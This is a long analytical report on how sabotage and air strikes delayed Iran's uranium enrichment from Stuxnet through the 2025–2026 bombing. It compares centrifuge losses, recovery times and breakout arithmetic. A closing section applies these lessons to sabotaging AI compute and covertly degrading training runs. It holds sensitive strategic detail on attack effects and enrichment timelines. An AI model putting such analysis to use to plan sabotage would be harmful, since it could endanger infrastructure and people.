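Other plans fell further behind. In a notice dated 9 April, two days before the explosion, Iran told the IAEA that it would install six more IR-1 cascades, or 1,024 machines. On 17 April it added a plan for four more IR-4 cascades. By mid-November it had installed one of the IR-1 cascades and none of the IR-4 cascades. The repairs may have taken machines and technicians that Iran needed for this work. But the attack cannot explain all of the delay, because Iran had not started installing its planned IR-6 cascade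 either, and the loss of the assembly building had already slowed work on that model.

### Broken machines and spare ones

The Institute concluded in June that the attack appeared to have destroyed 15 IR-1 cascades and three IR-2m cascades, or about 3,050 centrifuges. It inferred this from which cascades were not receiving gas. But a cascade may also be idle because its converters or wiring are damaged, or because workers are replacing its pipes. The inference is especially doubtful for the IR-2ms. Six IR-2m cascades were in place in late May and three of them were idle, but Iran had been feeding gas to only four before the attack, so at least two of the six may not have started yet.

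The pilot plant is a further reason for caution. Kamalvandi said the entire complex had lost power, yet the two main cascades in the pilot plant were working six days later. Either emergency power kept them running or most of their centrifuges survived the shutdown.

Between late May and late August, Iran brought back 14 IR-1 cascades with about 2,360 machines. If it had to replace them all, it did so at nearly 800 a month, about five times as fast as it was adding centrifuges in late 2009. That pace would have required a large stock of finished machines. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran had enough stored IR-1s and IR-2ms to replace its losses, which is likely because the 2015 nuclear deal had put many centrifuges into storage and allowed Iran to use stored IR-1s to replace failed ones. Alternatively, many of the idle machines may never have broken.

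If Iran replaced thousands of centrifuges, the attack used up spares that it would have needed to recover from another one. If most of the machines survived, the attack's main effect was the delay while Iran inspected and repaired them. The number of IR-1s withdrawn from storage would help show which happened, but the IAEA had lost access to its camera recordings there in February, seven weeks before the explosion. Albright and colleagues note that inspectors usually also know how many broken machines leave the cascade halls, because the machines contain traces of uranium, but the IAEA rarely publishes the number.

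### The step to 60 percent

Soon after the attack, on 13 April, Iran told the IAEA that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent at the pilot plant. The IAEA (2021) reported that Iran had begun by 17 April, using one cascade of IR-4s and one of IR-6s, and had declared an enrichment level of 55.3 percent. A sample that inspectors took five days later contained uranium enriched up to 63 percent.

Starting so soon took little new equipment, because both cascades were already making 5 percent uranium and Iran had a large stock of it to feed into them. On 21 April, Iran cut production of 60 percent uranium from two cascades to one, according to Reuters (2021), and used the IR-4s to make 20 percent uranium from what the IR-6s left over. Iran had listed this arrangement as an option in its notice of 13 April, so the change was not necessarily a sign of technical trouble or restraint. It resumed using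 both cascades for 60 percent uranium in August. The stock of 60 percent uranium grew from 2.4 kilograms on 22 May to 10.0 on 30 August and 17.7 on 6 November.

Of the steps Iran took that April, the move to 60 percent enrichment is the most likely to have been a reaction to the attack. An Iranian official described it as a response, and the timing supports him. The IAEA's dated list of Iranian notices from that spring includes new cascades in March but nothing about 60 percent until two days after the explosion. Iran's plans for more IR-1 cascades and for all eight advanced cascades that inspectors found on 21 April predate the attack. Murphy (2021), in *Iran Adds Machines at Enrichment Plant Struck by Blast*, reported these cascades ten days after the explosion, but the IAEA had seen workers installing the fifth IR-2m cascade in early March.

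But Iran was already escalating and had other reasons to continue. A law passed in December 2020 required it to expand the programme unless the United States lifted its sanctions, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report February 2021* (2021). Iran began enriching to 20 percent in January. Shafaq News' *Iran installed advanced enriching machines in Natanz, IAEA says* (2021), published before the attack, described a new cascade as the latest of many steps to put pressure on President Biden. Talks on reviving the nuclear deal had opened in Vienna days before the attack, and on 10 April Iran had publicly started a batch of IR-6 centrifuges.

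The damage at Natanz threatened to weaken Iran's position in those talks, and enriching uranium to 60 percent was a quick way to strengthen it. Zarif said openly that the attack would improve Iran's negotiating position. Misztal and Ruhe also saw the decision to enrich to 60 percent as an attempt to regain leverage, and thought it did not materially change breakout time for the moment. On this reading, the attack gave Iran a reason to act at once, and the talks made a dramatic step more useful.

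The attack therefore probably determined when Iran began enriching to 60 percent and gave it a public justification. It is much less certain that Iran would have stayed at 20 percent without the attack. The law, the deadlock over sanctions and the working cascades would still have been there, and Iran could have taken the same step at the next difficult moment in the talks. An Iranian document or a credible witness dating the decision to before 11 April would weaken the case that the attack caused it, but Iran's public notices are not enough to establish when its leaders decided.

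Misztal and Ruhe were right that the first few kilograms mattered little. In September Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran's 60 percent stock could yield about 5 of the 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium needed for a bomb. By November they found that Iran's 20 and 60 percent stocks together were enough for one bomb, without any of the 5 percent uranium that the underground plant produced. By then, another power cut in those halls would have done little to delay a first bomb.

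## The bombing of 2025 and 2026 as a comparison

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed all three of Iran's working enrichment plants, and 17 months later there was no public evidence that any had restarted. No covert attack had stopped enrichment for nearly that long. Estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to many years, because some officials were referring to the plants and others to the uranium or the bomb. The bombing also ended the inspections that had let outsiders check such estimates.

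### What Iran had by June 2025

The IAEA reported 125 full-sized cascades at Natanz and Fordow, with more than 20,000 centrifuges. The Institute put the total closer to 22,000, about 14,700 of them advanced, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The two totals hardly conflict, since 125 cascades of 164 to 174 machines would hold between 20,500 and 21,750. By Iran Watch's ratings, and counting every advanced machine at the lower rating of 4 units, the installed capacity was at least:

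14,700 × 4 + 7,300 × 0.8 ≈ 65,000 SWU a year

That is about five times the Institute's estimate for November 2021, though it includes machines that were installed but idle.

The stock of enriched uranium had grown too. On 13 June, the day the bombing began, the IAEA estimated it at 9,875 kilograms, including 6,024 enriched up to 5 percent and 440.9 enriched up to 60 percent. Iran had been making 60 percent uranium since the week after the 2021 blackout, and had added 32 kilograms of it in the four weeks before the bombing. Davenport (2025, *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*) calculated that more than 400 kilograms would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) adds that 60 percent uranium can also be used in a weapon without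 further enrichment, and that 40 kilograms is enough for a bomb of one design.

### What the strikes destroyed

On 13 June 2025 Israel destroyed the above-ground pilot plant at Natanz and the site's electrical equipment. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought the loss of power had probably ruined nearly all of the 15,000 centrifuges running underground, according to JNS's *IAEA* (2025). But almost all the IR-1 cascades stopped by the 2021 blackout were running again within five months, which is a reason to doubt that a power failure alone could do that much damage.

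This time, bombs also hit the underground halls at Natanz. Albright and Faragasso's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes* reports that satellite pictures from 14 June show small craters above the halls, of the kind that earth-penetrating weapons leave. On 22 June the United States dropped one or two of its largest bunker-busting bombs on the same halls and twelve on Fordow, where it aimed at a ventilation shaft and one end of the centrifuge hall. Based on satellite pictures, the IAEA judged that the underground plant at Natanz was extensively damaged and expected very significant damage at Fordow.

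The strikes also hit the places Iran would need for repairs. At Isfahan, they severely damaged the plant that makes uranium hexafluoride and destroyed the line for turning enriched uranium into metal, which a bomb core requires. They demolished two buildings at the Karaj component workshop and hit a rotor workshop in Tehran, as well as the workshop in Isfahan that had taken over equipment from Karaj after the 2021 sabotage. Iran had recovered from earlier attacks by using spare centrifuges and making new ones, and both would now be harder.

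In September 2025 the Institute concluded that the attacks had "destroyed or made inoperative" all of Iran's installed centrifuges, almost 22,000 machines. That wording would include an intact centrifuge in a hall without power. After the 2021 blackout, the Institute had counted idle cascades as destroyed, which proved doubtful. Its conclusion is more likely to be right this time because the damage was far heavier, but nobody has published a count from inside the halls.

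Much of the uranium probably survived. According to Israel National News' *IAEA*, Grossi said in October 2025 that the strikes had left it largely unaffected, and he put the stock enriched to 60 percent at about 400 kilograms. Albright and Faragasso also warned about centrifuges that Iran had made but not yet installed.

### The estimates of the delay

| Source | Date | Estimate | What it describes |
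|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, early report | June 2025 | "Maybe a few months" | Delay to the nuclear programme |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US director of national intelligence | June 2025 | Years | Time to rebuild Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June 2025 | "Many years" | Delay to building nuclear weapons |
| Grossi | 29 June 2025 | Months, or less | Time to get a few cascades running |
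| Pentagon | 2 July 2025 | One to two years | Delay to the nuclear programme |
| US intelligence, reported by Reuters | May 2026 | About a year | Total time needed for a bomb |

Gabbard and Grossi could both be right, because replacing three industrial sites could well take years, while a few cascades need only a modest hall, electricity and some surviving machines. Grossi's "months" fits what Iran did in 2020, when it began feeding gas into an underground cascade of IR-2ms just under four months after announcing it, though Iran had a finished hall then and may not have one now.

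A few cascades matter because Iran had already done most of the enrichment. Using Iran Watch's figure of 110 units of work to get from 60 percent to enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, a single cascade of 174 IR-6s would need:

110 / (174 × 6.6) years ≈ 5 weeks

A cascade of IR-2ms would take about eight weeks. Destroying 99 percent of the centrifuges would therefore add little to breakout time if Iran could still reach its 60 percent enriched uranium and had one working cascade left. The five-week estimate leaves out the time needed to dig out the uranium and set up the machines, which after the bombing was probably longer than the enrichment time.

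The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Pentagon also disagreed about the facts. Officials who described the agency's report to CNN said the centrifuges were largely intact, which is hard to reconcile with the damage that the IAEA and the Institute saw. The agency had written the report within days of the strikes and rated its confidence as low. Its finding that the uranium had survived was better supported. According to Al-Monitor's *Pentagon* (2025), the Pentagon's spokesman thought the delay was "probably closer to two years", but nobody in the administration explained which intelligence the figure came from. President Trump had already declared the programme "obliterated", which gave officials a strong reason to prefer long estimates.

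Iranian officials had the opposite incentive, to play down the damage. Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei said the strikes had achieved nothing significant, but his foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, conceded that Fordow was "seriously and heavily damaged".

### Damage to weapon-building

The Israeli estimate of many years was about building a weapon, and the best evidence for it is damage outside the enrichment plants. Albright and Faragasso treat this damage as a separate setback. They list strikes on the metal line at Isfahan and on the past and present headquarters of the military organisation linked to Iran's earlier weapons work. Israel also killed more than a dozen senior nuclear scientists, according to Davenport. Albright and Faragasso concluded that even a crude weapon, too bulky for a missile, would now take Iran significantly longer to build.

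Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, went further and argued that Iran could not make a weapon without a plant to convert uranium gas into metal, so it hardly mattered where the uranium was. His argument holds only until Iran builds another plant. Albright and Faragasso call the loss a bottleneck and expect that a secret replacement would be risky and might take a long time. They think the deaths of the scientists disrupted weapon-building in the short term, a more modest claim than a delay of many years.

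The Institute has not quantified any of this. In September 2025 it called estimates of how long Iran would need to make a bomb from its uranium "fraught with uncertainty". For the first time in over 15 years, it also gave no breakout estimate, because it would have had to guess how many centrifuges still worked and how much uranium Iran could reach.

### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and Trump gave Iran's nuclear programme as a main reason. But Gabbard told Congress in writing that year that the June 2025 strikes had obliterated the enrichment programme and that Iran had not tried to rebuild it since, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026).

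Accounts differ on how much the new war affected nuclear sites. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026) reports no major strikes on them since June 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) notes that the IAEA listed new attacks on the Karaj workshop, a heavy water plant and a plant producing uranium concentrate. It also refers to strikes on weapons-related sites between February and April. Both can be accurate if "major" means on the scale of the attacks on Natanz and Fordow.

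In May 2026 Reuters reported that US intelligence still estimated that Iran would need about a year to build a bomb. By that estimate, the new strikes had added little delay. This is plausible, because the new targets that the IAEA listed had little to do with turning 60 percent enriched uranium into a first weapon. The Institute has complained that the IAEA's reports leave out the weapons-related sites, and damage there could justify a longer estimate. But the Institute has not published its own estimate, and the reasoning behind the US estimate is not public.

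### How the estimates have held up

The bombed plants have been out of action for longer than the shorter forecasts implied. Grossi told the UN Security Council on 27 October 2026 that the IAEA had seen no repair or rebuilding at any damaged facility since June 2025. The lower end of the Pentagon's range has thus passed without visible repairs. Grossi's own estimate was of what Iran could do, so the lack of visible rebuilding doesn't prove it wrong.

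The lost production is also much larger than after any covert attack. In early 2025 the underground plant at Natanz was making about 27 kilograms a day of hexafluoride enriched up to 5 percent. If it would otherwise have kept that pace, and has made nothing since, then by mid-November 2026 Iran had lost:

27 kilograms × 518 days ≈ 14,000 kilograms

This is a net delay of 17 months and rising, compared with just under three months for the losses blamed on Stuxnet. At its last known rate of growth, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent would have passed 1,000 kilograms by then. But Iran already had enough for several bombs, so the lost production would delay a large arsenal much more than a first weapon.

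It is unclear how much of the 17 months the physical damage explains. Iran has little reason to rebuild a known plant while the countries that bombed it threaten to do so again, and it has kept building elsewhere. Gulf News' *Iran’s mysterious underground complex* (2026) reports that analysts at the Institute found work on a large underground complex at Behjatabad, between Isfahan and Natanz, which began in December 2025 and expanded quickly through 2026. In their assessment of 25 November 2026, they called its purpose unclear and did not rule out a nuclear one. If Iran had workers and machinery to spare for this, its failure to repair Natanz was probably at least partly a choice.

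### What nobody can now count

Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost daily. Inspections stopped when the bombing began, and by the end of June the IAEA had decided to withdraw its inspectors. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities, but this access ended with the new war. Since February 2026 inspectors have inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, according to *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (Israel National News, 2026).

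According to the IAEA's confidential report of 13 November 2026, the agency cannot locate the 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent uranium or another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026) takes the second figure from Bloomberg. That figure is exactly the sum of the agency's June 2025 estimates for uranium enriched up to 2, 5 and 20 percent, so it is an old inventory, not a new measurement. The IAEA also said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material.

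The report singles out the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Reuters reports that diplomats believe it is in the tunnels at Isfahan, though one senior diplomat said the location was still unknown. The Institute also placed it there in September 2025, but thought Iran had probably not installed centrifuges and the plant was not ready to operate. That judgment was more than a year old when the IAEA reported. Grossi had said in March 2026 that much of the 60 percent uranium was in the same tunnels, so a working plant there could have its feed material nearby.

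Another possible site is Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, probably where Iran started digging a centrifuge hall after the 2020 explosion. *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's secretive facility* (Yeung, 2026) reports that Israel believes Iran has stored some of its enriched uranium and advanced centrifuges there. *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026) reports that Western intelligence has tracked centrifuges moving in since autumn 2025, but that an attack would require proof of nuclear activity. Both intelligence claims come from one side in a war, and nobody has independently confirmed them.

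After the 2021 blackout, inspectors' counts showed that the nine-month estimate was too long. Satellites can show whether Iran is clearing rubble at Natanz, but a few cascades in a tunnel could run without visible change at the bombed plants. Grossi's finding of no repairs is therefore weak evidence of whether Iran has recovered somewhere else. Even a full inspection would not show how many spare machines Iran had before the bombing, because the record of centrifuge manufacture ends in 2021.

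Iran also has a military reason to keep inspectors out. Deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi said in November 2026 that inspectors would get no access until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026), he suggested that they probably wanted to see how well American weapons had worked. Whatever the inspectors' motives, the attackers would learn this from a count of the surviving centrifuges, and it would help them decide what to bomb next.

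## What the attacks have in common and where they differ

Iran lost weeks or months of uranium production to each covert attack on Natanz. The longest delay that can be traced to one of them with some confidence was to mass production of the IR-6 centrifuge, and it was caused by the explosion that damaged no running centrifuges. The table compares all the attacks, including the one on the Karaj component workshop in June 2021.

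| Attack | What it hit | Capacity lost | First delay estimates | Observed recovery | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2007 to 2010 | Running IR-1s | About 1,000 of 8,692 installed machines (12 percent); machines enriching fell 23 percent | Two to five years | 9 to 10 months for installed machines, 17 to 20 for machines enriching | Almost no new cascades for two years, then over 10,000 machines in the next two |
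| Explosion, July 2020 | Assembly building for advanced centrifuges | No running machines; about three-quarters of the building | Months (Iran); one to two years (Israeli officials and outside experts) | 7 months for the number of advanced machines enriching; about two years or more for mass assembly | IR-6s at about half their target 23 months later |
| Blackout, April 2021 | Power supply to the underground halls | About a quarter of capacity still idle after six weeks | Quick repair (Iran); at least nine months (intelligence officials) | Just over 3 months for capacity, 5 to 7 for output | Advanced cascades 3 to 6 months late |
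| Karaj, June 2021 | Component workshop | Unknown | Iran said it had foiled the attack | Under five months | No clear effect on machine counts |
| Bombing, June 2025 | All three enrichment plants and many workshops | Probably all of about 22,000 machines | "Maybe a few months" to "many years" | None visible after 17 months | No known production |
| War of 2026 | A workshop, two other plants and weapons-related sites | No enrichment plant known to be working beforehand | No change to the time needed for a bomb (US intelligence) | None visible | Unknown |

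The share of the assembly building destroyed comes from Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. The recovery time for Karaj is an upper limit because it is based on a press report, mentioned by Israel National News, that production had resumed by mid-November 2021.

### Why early estimates ran high

Most of the long early estimates of the delay caused by the three attacks on Natanz before 2025 were too high. Rouhi (2020), in *Explosion at Natanz*, recalled that the first estimates for Stuxnet were three to five years and that later analyses found it might have had no significant effect. After the blackout, The Jerusalem Post's *The truth about the Natanz explosion impact revealed* concluded that neither the nine-month estimate nor Iran's claim of minor damage was true. The 2025 bombing differs because the plants have already been out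 of action for longer than the shortest estimates suggested.

Most of the long estimates of delay for the 2020 and 2021 attacks came from unnamed officials with an interest in making the operations look successful, which partly explains why the estimates were so long. But self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because Langner had no such stake in Stuxnet and still suggested a delay of two years.

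Another error was to treat the time needed to repair a building as the delay to the programme. According to Rouhi, the Institute for Science and International Security thought in July 2020 that replacing the assembly building would take at least a year. That was far too short. Iran decided to put the replacement under a mountain, and the Institute's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* found it still not operating five months after the June 2025 war. But in April 2021, nine months after the explosion, Iran opened an interim workshop, probably in the half-basement of an administration building where it had once assembled IR-1s. Forecasts of the delay to advanced centrifuges as a whole were too long.

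The long estimates also seem to have given too little weight to Iran's ability to substitute spare equipment and material for what it lost. After the explosion Iran probably used IR-2ms from storage, and after the blackout it could draw on spare IR-1s and a reserve of partly enriched uranium. Outsiders could have known about much of this, since the 2015 nuclear agreement had put more than 13,000 dismantled centrifuges into storage at Natanz under IAEA seal.

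Some early forecasts got the delay right, mainly because they specified what would be delayed. Two weeks after the 2020 explosion, The Times of Israel's *Blasts at Natanz site batter but don't break Iran nuclear pursuits* (2020) argued that Iran might have lost the ability to build advanced centrifuges but that its uranium stock would probably keep growing. It quoted Sima Shine, a former Mossad official, who expected the same. The Strategist's *What caused the explosion at a nuclear facility in central Iran?* also doubted that the loss would significantly set back enrichment.

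Vague terms still make newer estimates hard to compare. On 5 May 2026, Israel Hayom's *US intelligence assess Iran's nuclear timeline unchanged despite strikes on key sites* (2026) reported the American view that the new war had not lengthened Iran's path to a bomb. Three days later, Vilches Arguello (2026), in *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*, described an Institute assessment that the strikes had significantly damaged Iran's ability to develop one. Both assessments may describe the same damage. Losing weapons laboratories and staff is a setback, but it need not lengthen the total time to a bomb if another step takes longer.

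### The best case for a longer estimate

The 2020 forecast of a one- to two-year delay holds up best of the estimates made after covert attacks, provided it refers to mass production of the IR-6. Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *Video Walk-Through of Iran's New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center*, studied an official Iranian video of the interim workshop, which showed small rooms, few staff and 20 rigs for straightening and balancing rotors. They estimated that the workshop could assemble a few hundred to several hundred centrifuges a year, compared with several thousand at the destroyed building. By late May 2022, Iran had installed about 545 IR-6s, although a law had required 1,000 by late 2021. Albright and Burkhard linked the shortfall to the loss of the building.

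The loss of the building is a convincing but probably incomplete explanation. The same video showed that Iran had changed the IR-6's design since 2015 and was apparently replacing its carbon-fibre bellows, which had proved difficult to make, with metal ones. Continuing design changes would have slowed production even in a perfect building. The old building was equipped to produce thousands of centrifuges a year, but it had never done so.

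The shortage of advanced centrifuges of all types was over by late 2022. *Updated Highlights of Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges for December 2022* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2022) reports 1,740 new ones in one quarter, bringing the total to 4,515. Iran's installed capacity was its highest ever, at about 24,500 SWU a year. But 1,566 of the new machines were IR-2ms of unknown origin. Iran may have made them recently or hidden them before the 2015 agreement, when it was suspected of building 3,000 and installing only about 1,000. If they came from a hidden stock, the increase is weak evidence that Iran could again assemble centrifuges in large numbers, and the delay in regaining that ability could have lasted well beyond two years.

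### What governed the length of the delay

The time needed to replace lost centrifuges can be roughly estimated as:

time to find the fault + (machines lost − usable spares) / machines made per month

Repairs to power, pipes and halls can add to this. An attack on running centrifuges increases the number lost, and its effect ends when spares are installed. An attack on a centrifuge factory reduces the number made per month. That matters only once the operator wants to expand or runs out of spares, but it can then cause delays for years.

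The number of spares explains much of the difference between the cases. If Iran had enough stored centrifuges to cover its losses in 2021, as the Institute concluded, the delay was only the time needed to repair the halls and install the replacements. After Stuxnet, Iran had thousands of idle centrifuges but may not have trusted many of them. The number for 2025 is unknown. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* points out that nearly 4,000 installed centrifuges were not running when the bombing began, which made them less vulnerable to the blasts, and that Iran might be able to salvage some.

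Iran's earlier pace gives an idea of how long a full replacement would take after the bombing. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* counted about 1,889 advanced machines in September 2021, and by June 2025 there were about 14,700. That is an average of some 3,400 a year:

14,700 / 3,400 ≈ 4.3 years

The time needed would fall to about three years if all the idle machines were advanced models and survived. Damage to the workshops would lengthen it. At the same pace, Iran could make the 174 machines for a single cascade in less than three weeks.

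Iran may also have recovered more slowly from Stuxnet than from the 2021 attack because it didn't know the cause of the damage. In 2021 it knew at once that it had lost power, and by 20 April it had replaced the damaged cables, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It brought about 2,360 IR-1s back into use within four and a half months. After Stuxnet it had only about 1,150 to bring back but needed roughly four times as long. Iran also had less experience and faced stricter sanctions in 2010, so this comparison can't show how much of the extra time went on diagnosis.

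Repeating an attack should lengthen the delay by using up spares and interrupting repairs. The blackout came nine months after the explosion, and the attack at Karaj came ten weeks after the blackout. The Washington Institute's *Iran Nuclear Watchdog Report Suggests Impact of Suspected Israeli Sabotage* raised the possibility that Iran had only just recovered from the explosion when the blackout struck. Attacks at these intervals still only slowed the underground plant's growth, and by November 2021 it had more capacity in use than before the blackout.

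Since June 2025 the threat of another attack may have been as important as the damage. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations, American intelligence agencies watch the tunnels at Isfahan where much of the 60 percent uranium is thought to be buried, and say they are highly confident they could detect and respond to an attempt to dig it out. If that is what keeps Iran from trying, the delay will last only as long as the surveillance and the threat do.

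### Did sabotage buy time for diplomacy?

Soon after the 2015 agreement, Jeff Landale and Sascha Meinrath wrote in *The troubling Stuxnet effect*, an opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, that there were strong reasons to believe the worm had delayed enrichment long enough for diplomats to reach a settlement. They rejected the idea that it had pushed either side to negotiate, and acknowledged that nobody will know whether the delay was meaningful until governments declassify the relevant documents.

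The physical delay Stuxnet caused can't explain much about the agreement, which came too long afterward. Iran accepted an interim deal in November 2013, almost four years after the losses in module A26. In the two years before that deal, it installed more than 10,000 centrifuges and increased the number enriching from 6,500 to 10,200, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nonproliferation Impact of Iran Nuclear Deal Implementation Day* (2016). If Stuxnet set back the plant's expansion by half a year, Iran would otherwise have reached its November 2013 size in about May 2013, and it is hard to see why that would have prevented an agreement.

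A better version of the argument is that Israel did not bomb Iran before talks could succeed because its leaders believed the delay would be long. Exaggerated estimates of the delay could have had the same effect as accurate ones. Testing this would require records of what Israeli leaders believed between 2010 and 2013 and how close they came to ordering an attack.

The agreement also provides a benchmark for the delay. By January 2016 Iran had removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, about 13 times the number usually attributed to Stuxnet, leaving 6,104 IR-1s. The Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21* reports that the number at Natanz fell from over 16,000 to 5,060. Iran also shipped out more than 8.5 tons of low-enriched uranium. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Secretary Moniz Statement on Anniversary of JCPOA Implementation Day* (2017) gives a higher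 figure of 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of enriched uranium, probably because the department counted the material differently. None of the covert attacks removed a significant amount of uranium.

The Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance* lists how long each limit was to last. The cap on the number of centrifuges and the ban on making new IR-1s were to last 10 years. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium only at Natanz, to no more than 3.67 percent, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of the product. The IAEA was to monitor centrifuge production for 20 years.

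In practice the limits lasted a much shorter time. The United States withdrew in 2018, and by autumn 2019 Iran was adding advanced centrifuges again. Suppose that without the agreement Iran would have kept 10,200 machines enriching, and count only the three and a half years from January 2016 to mid-2019:

(10,200 − 5,060) × 3.5 years ≈ 18,000 machine-years

Calculated the same way, the losses blamed on Stuxnet come to about 1,200 machine-years. The agreement therefore reduced Iran's enrichment by roughly 15 times as much, even without counting the uranium Iran gave up. The Arms Control Association, which supported the agreement, thought that without it Iran would have been running nearly 15,000 machines by January 2016, which would make the difference larger.

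The agreement was also easier to reverse than this comparison suggests. The centrifuges were stored rather than destroyed, and Iran later used some of them to recover from sabotage. The agreement's limits also depended on both governments continuing to accept them, whereas a change of government could not undo the destruction of a centrifuge.

Sabotage can also interfere with talks. Within days of the blackout, the National Iranian American Council (NIAC), an American group that favours diplomacy with Iran, warned that it could derail talks on restoring the agreement and weaken the American position. The talks continued, with another round due to begin on 29 November 2021 (Euronews, 2021). They never restored the agreement, but the dispute over sanctions alone could explain that.

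### Did the attacks make Iran expand, bury and hide its plants?

Rouhi predicted in July 2020 that sabotage would lead Iran to speed up its programme, move sensitive work underground and cooperate less with inspectors, and Iran did all three. A prediction is better evidence than an explanation offered afterwards, but Iran had other reasons for each of these actions.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that the attacks led Iran to expand enrichment. After the United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei ordered preparations for a drastic increase in enrichment capacity. By the Institute's count, the number of advanced centrifuges was already rising in autumn 2019, months before the explosion. The law requiring 1,000 IR-6s passed in December 2020, shortly after the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a senior nuclear official. His death may have helped it pass,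 but by then Iran had been breaking the agreement's limits for more than a year. The move to 60 percent enrichment is the step that an attack most plausibly brought forward. But Iran has not visibly rebuilt the enrichment plants since the much heavier attacks of 2025.

Iran also began burying sensitive work before the sabotage. It put the main halls at Natanz underground from the start and chose the Fordow site in 2007. The Institute for Science and International Security dates another tunnel complex near Natanz to the same year. These choices suggest a fear of air strikes. But Iran decided to put assembly work under a mountain only after the explosion at the assembly building, and the explosion very probably caused the move. The new site is also likely to be deeper than Fordow and to have much more floor space, according to the Institute's *Iran Continues to Harden Its New Natanz Tunnel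 Complex* (2022).

The evidence that attacks led Iran to hide its work is better, but only for some of its steps. Iran cut back monitoring in February 2021, when its main dispute was over American sanctions, and removed more cameras in early June 2022, around the time the IAEA's governing board censured it. But inspections continued until the bombing of June 2025, and Iran has since cited the threat of further strikes as its reason for keeping inspectors out. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed* quotes its complaint about "persistent, explicit, and public threats" from President Trump. That reason may be convenient, but it fits the timing. The loss of inspections is a real harm from the attacks. If Iran used the secrecy to rebuild, that would support part of Barzashka's claim that sabotage can leave Iran better off.

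### The limits of the sample

Only three of the six cases have reasonably good counts of centrifuges from before and after the attack: Stuxnet, the 2020 explosion and the 2021 blackout. Three cases are too few to separate the effects of the choice of target, the availability of spares, the diagnosis of the problem and repeated attacks, especially because each attack changed the conditions for the next.

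All six cases come from one country, Iran, which had unreliable first-generation centrifuges and faced sanctions for much of the period. The United States and Israel probably carried out most or all of the attacks. A country that could buy replacements freely might recover faster than Iran did, and one without a large reserve of old machines might recover more slowly.

The record also leaves out sabotage that nobody discovered. In a plant of 8,692 IR-1s, raising the yearly failure rate from the usual 10 percent to 13 percent would break about 260 more machines a year, and the IAEA's quarterly counts would not reveal the cause. Stuxnet went unidentified for at least two and a half years after its first known version appeared. In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security (2010) thought that if the attackers had wanted to do limited damage that was hard to detect, they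 "may have succeeded, at least for a while".

If some successful sabotage was mistaken for bad engineering, the known cases underestimate what covert attacks can achieve. They also exclude attempts that failed unnoticed, which has the opposite effect. Nobody outside the governments involved knows how many of either there were.

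## What carries over to commercial AI compute

The attacks on Natanz are a good guide to some of the ways sabotage would affect AI compute, meaning the chips, buildings, power and networks used to train and run AI models. Losing a factory would probably delay a rival longer than losing installed machines, and the first estimates of the damage would probably be wrong. The comparison is weaker for power cuts because chips, unlike centrifuges, don't break when they stop suddenly. A sabotage program called fast16 is a closer match than Stuxnet for covertly corrupting a training run, but nobody knows how much delay it caused.

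### Stuxnet as a model for slowing AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) brought Stuxnet into the debate on AI policy. The paper proposes that states could deter one another from racing to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks), because any state that tried would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The options range from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and the bombing of data centres. The paper describes covert sabotage, which would degrade a rival's training so that the finished model performs poorly, as "akin to Stuxnet".

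They expect a stalemate that "postpones the emergence of superintelligence", but in setting out the options they don't say for how long. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the delay would last, since a country can rebuild destroyed data centres and move training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to several critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say the aim is to hold off superintelligence "for some years", until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, but they don't estimate how long it would take to rebuild a data centre or move a training run.

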